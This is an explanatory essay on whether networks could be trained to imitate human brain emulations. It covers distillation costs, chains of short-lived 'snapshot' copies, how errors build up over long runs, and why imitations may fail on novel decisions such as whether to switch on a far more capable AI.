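If complete emulations need too much computing power to run, or are too hard to build, a network might learn to imitate a person instead. One way is *distillation*, in which developers train a smaller network to reproduce the output of a larger system, here an emulation. Binder cites an estimate that about 10^15 operations per second would be enough for the brain's cognitive work, roughly a thousandth of what a detailed simulation needs. This gap suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that a copy could run on far less computing power.

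Examples of long-term behaviour would be hard to get. One year of an emulated person's life provides about a million separate half-minute examples but only 52 week-long ones. At Binder's central running cost of $40,000 an hour, that year would cost about $350 million at human speed, or $70 million at five times human speed. The data might be enough to teach a network how the person responds over half a minute, but would include only one example of how a year changes the person's beliefs. Getting a thousand more such examples would mean running the emulation for a thousand more years.

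Binder therefore guesses that developers could distil the next few seconds of behaviour with fairly modest resources, but is much less confident about months or years. If the brain divides neatly into regions, recording spikes inside each one would give far more information per hour than watching behaviour. Distillation also raises a moral problem, because its training data could be years of a person's experience.

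Another approach, proposed in *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, gives each brain region its own neural network and needs no emulation to start with. Each network would learn to reproduce the data recorded from its region, and all of them together would learn to reproduce whole-brain signals such as EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp. Developers could also train a model on behaviour alone, as Centaur's developers did with people's choices, but a person's words and choices leave out most of what is in the brain.

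The McGovern Institute at MIT reports one researcher's view that there is no scientific consensus on how closely a digital model must match a person to be "good enough". The researcher also thinks people could be harmed by handing over their decisions to a model that isn't really them.

### How long a copy has to last

One participant in the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's essay expects early brain models to produce "snapshots", copies that behave like a person for a limited time, and suggested organising many of them. Each copy would start from the same saved state, read a task, pass parts of it to other copies, check their answers and write a report before someone switched it off. The hope is that people could trust each copy's judgement of the others' work more than an AI's.

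Copies that run for very short periods would spend all their time on handovers. If a copy needs 10 minutes to read its instructions and 10 to write its report, a 30-minute copy has 10 minutes left for the work, while a 10-hour copy has 9 hours and 40 minutes. Benson-Tilsen thinks 30-second copies could not tell good work from bad, so they would have to either let serious mistakes through or reject almost everything.

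The two then guessed how long each copy would have to last for such an organisation to "save the world" within five years. Benson-Tilsen doubted that 2 or even 30 minutes would be enough, found 5 to 10 hours just about plausible, and thought a month would probably be enough. Even at 10 hours, the copies might use computing power 100 to 10,000 times less efficiently than people working normally. The other participant gave six-month copies a better than 20% chance of success. Benson-Tilsen found this reasonable but thought a six-month copy would be about as hard to make as one that lasted indefinitely.

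Saving a copy's state after it has prepared for a task would reduce the computation needed. If each copy runs for ten hours and spends the first eight on the same background reading, one copy can do the reading and the rest can start from its saved state. Each of the rest then needs only a fifth of the computation, but it also inherits any problems that arose during the reading.

Benson-Tilsen also suggested a question for working scientists. If a problem took someone six months, could colleagues given the best possible notes at the halfway point have finished it in another four and a half months? If not, much of the progress was in that person's head, and a chain of short-lived copies would keep losing that kind of progress.

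### Why errors build up

A half-minute of conversation depends mostly on what a person already knows. Over a month, a person forms new memories, changes plans and learns from mistakes, so an emulation's learning rules, which are poorly understood, matter much more.

How fast a copy drifts from the original depends on the kind of error. Suppose its behaviour shifts by 0.1% a day, on some scale where 100% means a different person. If the shifts are random and independent, they partly cancel, and after 1,000 days the typical total is √1,000 × 0.1%, or about 3%. If they always go in the same direction, the total is 100%. The total could be even larger if errors cause more errors, for example if a copy that misremembers a colleague as slightly hostile starts to avoid the colleague and never corrects the memory.

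The participant who proposed the snapshots thought random noise in neurons' spikes might average out. Benson-Tilsen expects the errors to be systematic, because a real project would leave out or distort whole processes. A copy might then fail to form new concepts, or feel no dread of things the original would dread. Systematic errors seem more likely in any model that lacks the right learning rules. Small biases can ruin long climate simulations in the same way.

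### Decisions nobody has made before

Even a short imitation can fail in a new situation. Boltz-2 did well on small changes to familiar drugs but missed the improved compounds in an unfamiliar series, and Centaur often responded as if its instructions had not changed when they had. A network trained on a safety researcher's ordinary working days would probably do well on ordinary work but could likewise fail in unfamiliar situations.

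That limits the uses of such an imitation, because people want a trusted person's judgment mainly for unusual decisions, such as whether to switch on an AI far more capable than any before it. For routine questions they could ask the researcher, who would still be alive if the training data came from behaviour or harmless recordings.

An imitation of a person is easier to test while that person is alive. Developers could train it on data up to a certain date, then compare its choices with the person's own over the following months, much as AlphaFold's developers tested their system on structures released after its training cutoff. They would learn how far to trust its everyday judgement. They could not run the same test for a decision about handing over great power, because the person has probably never faced one.
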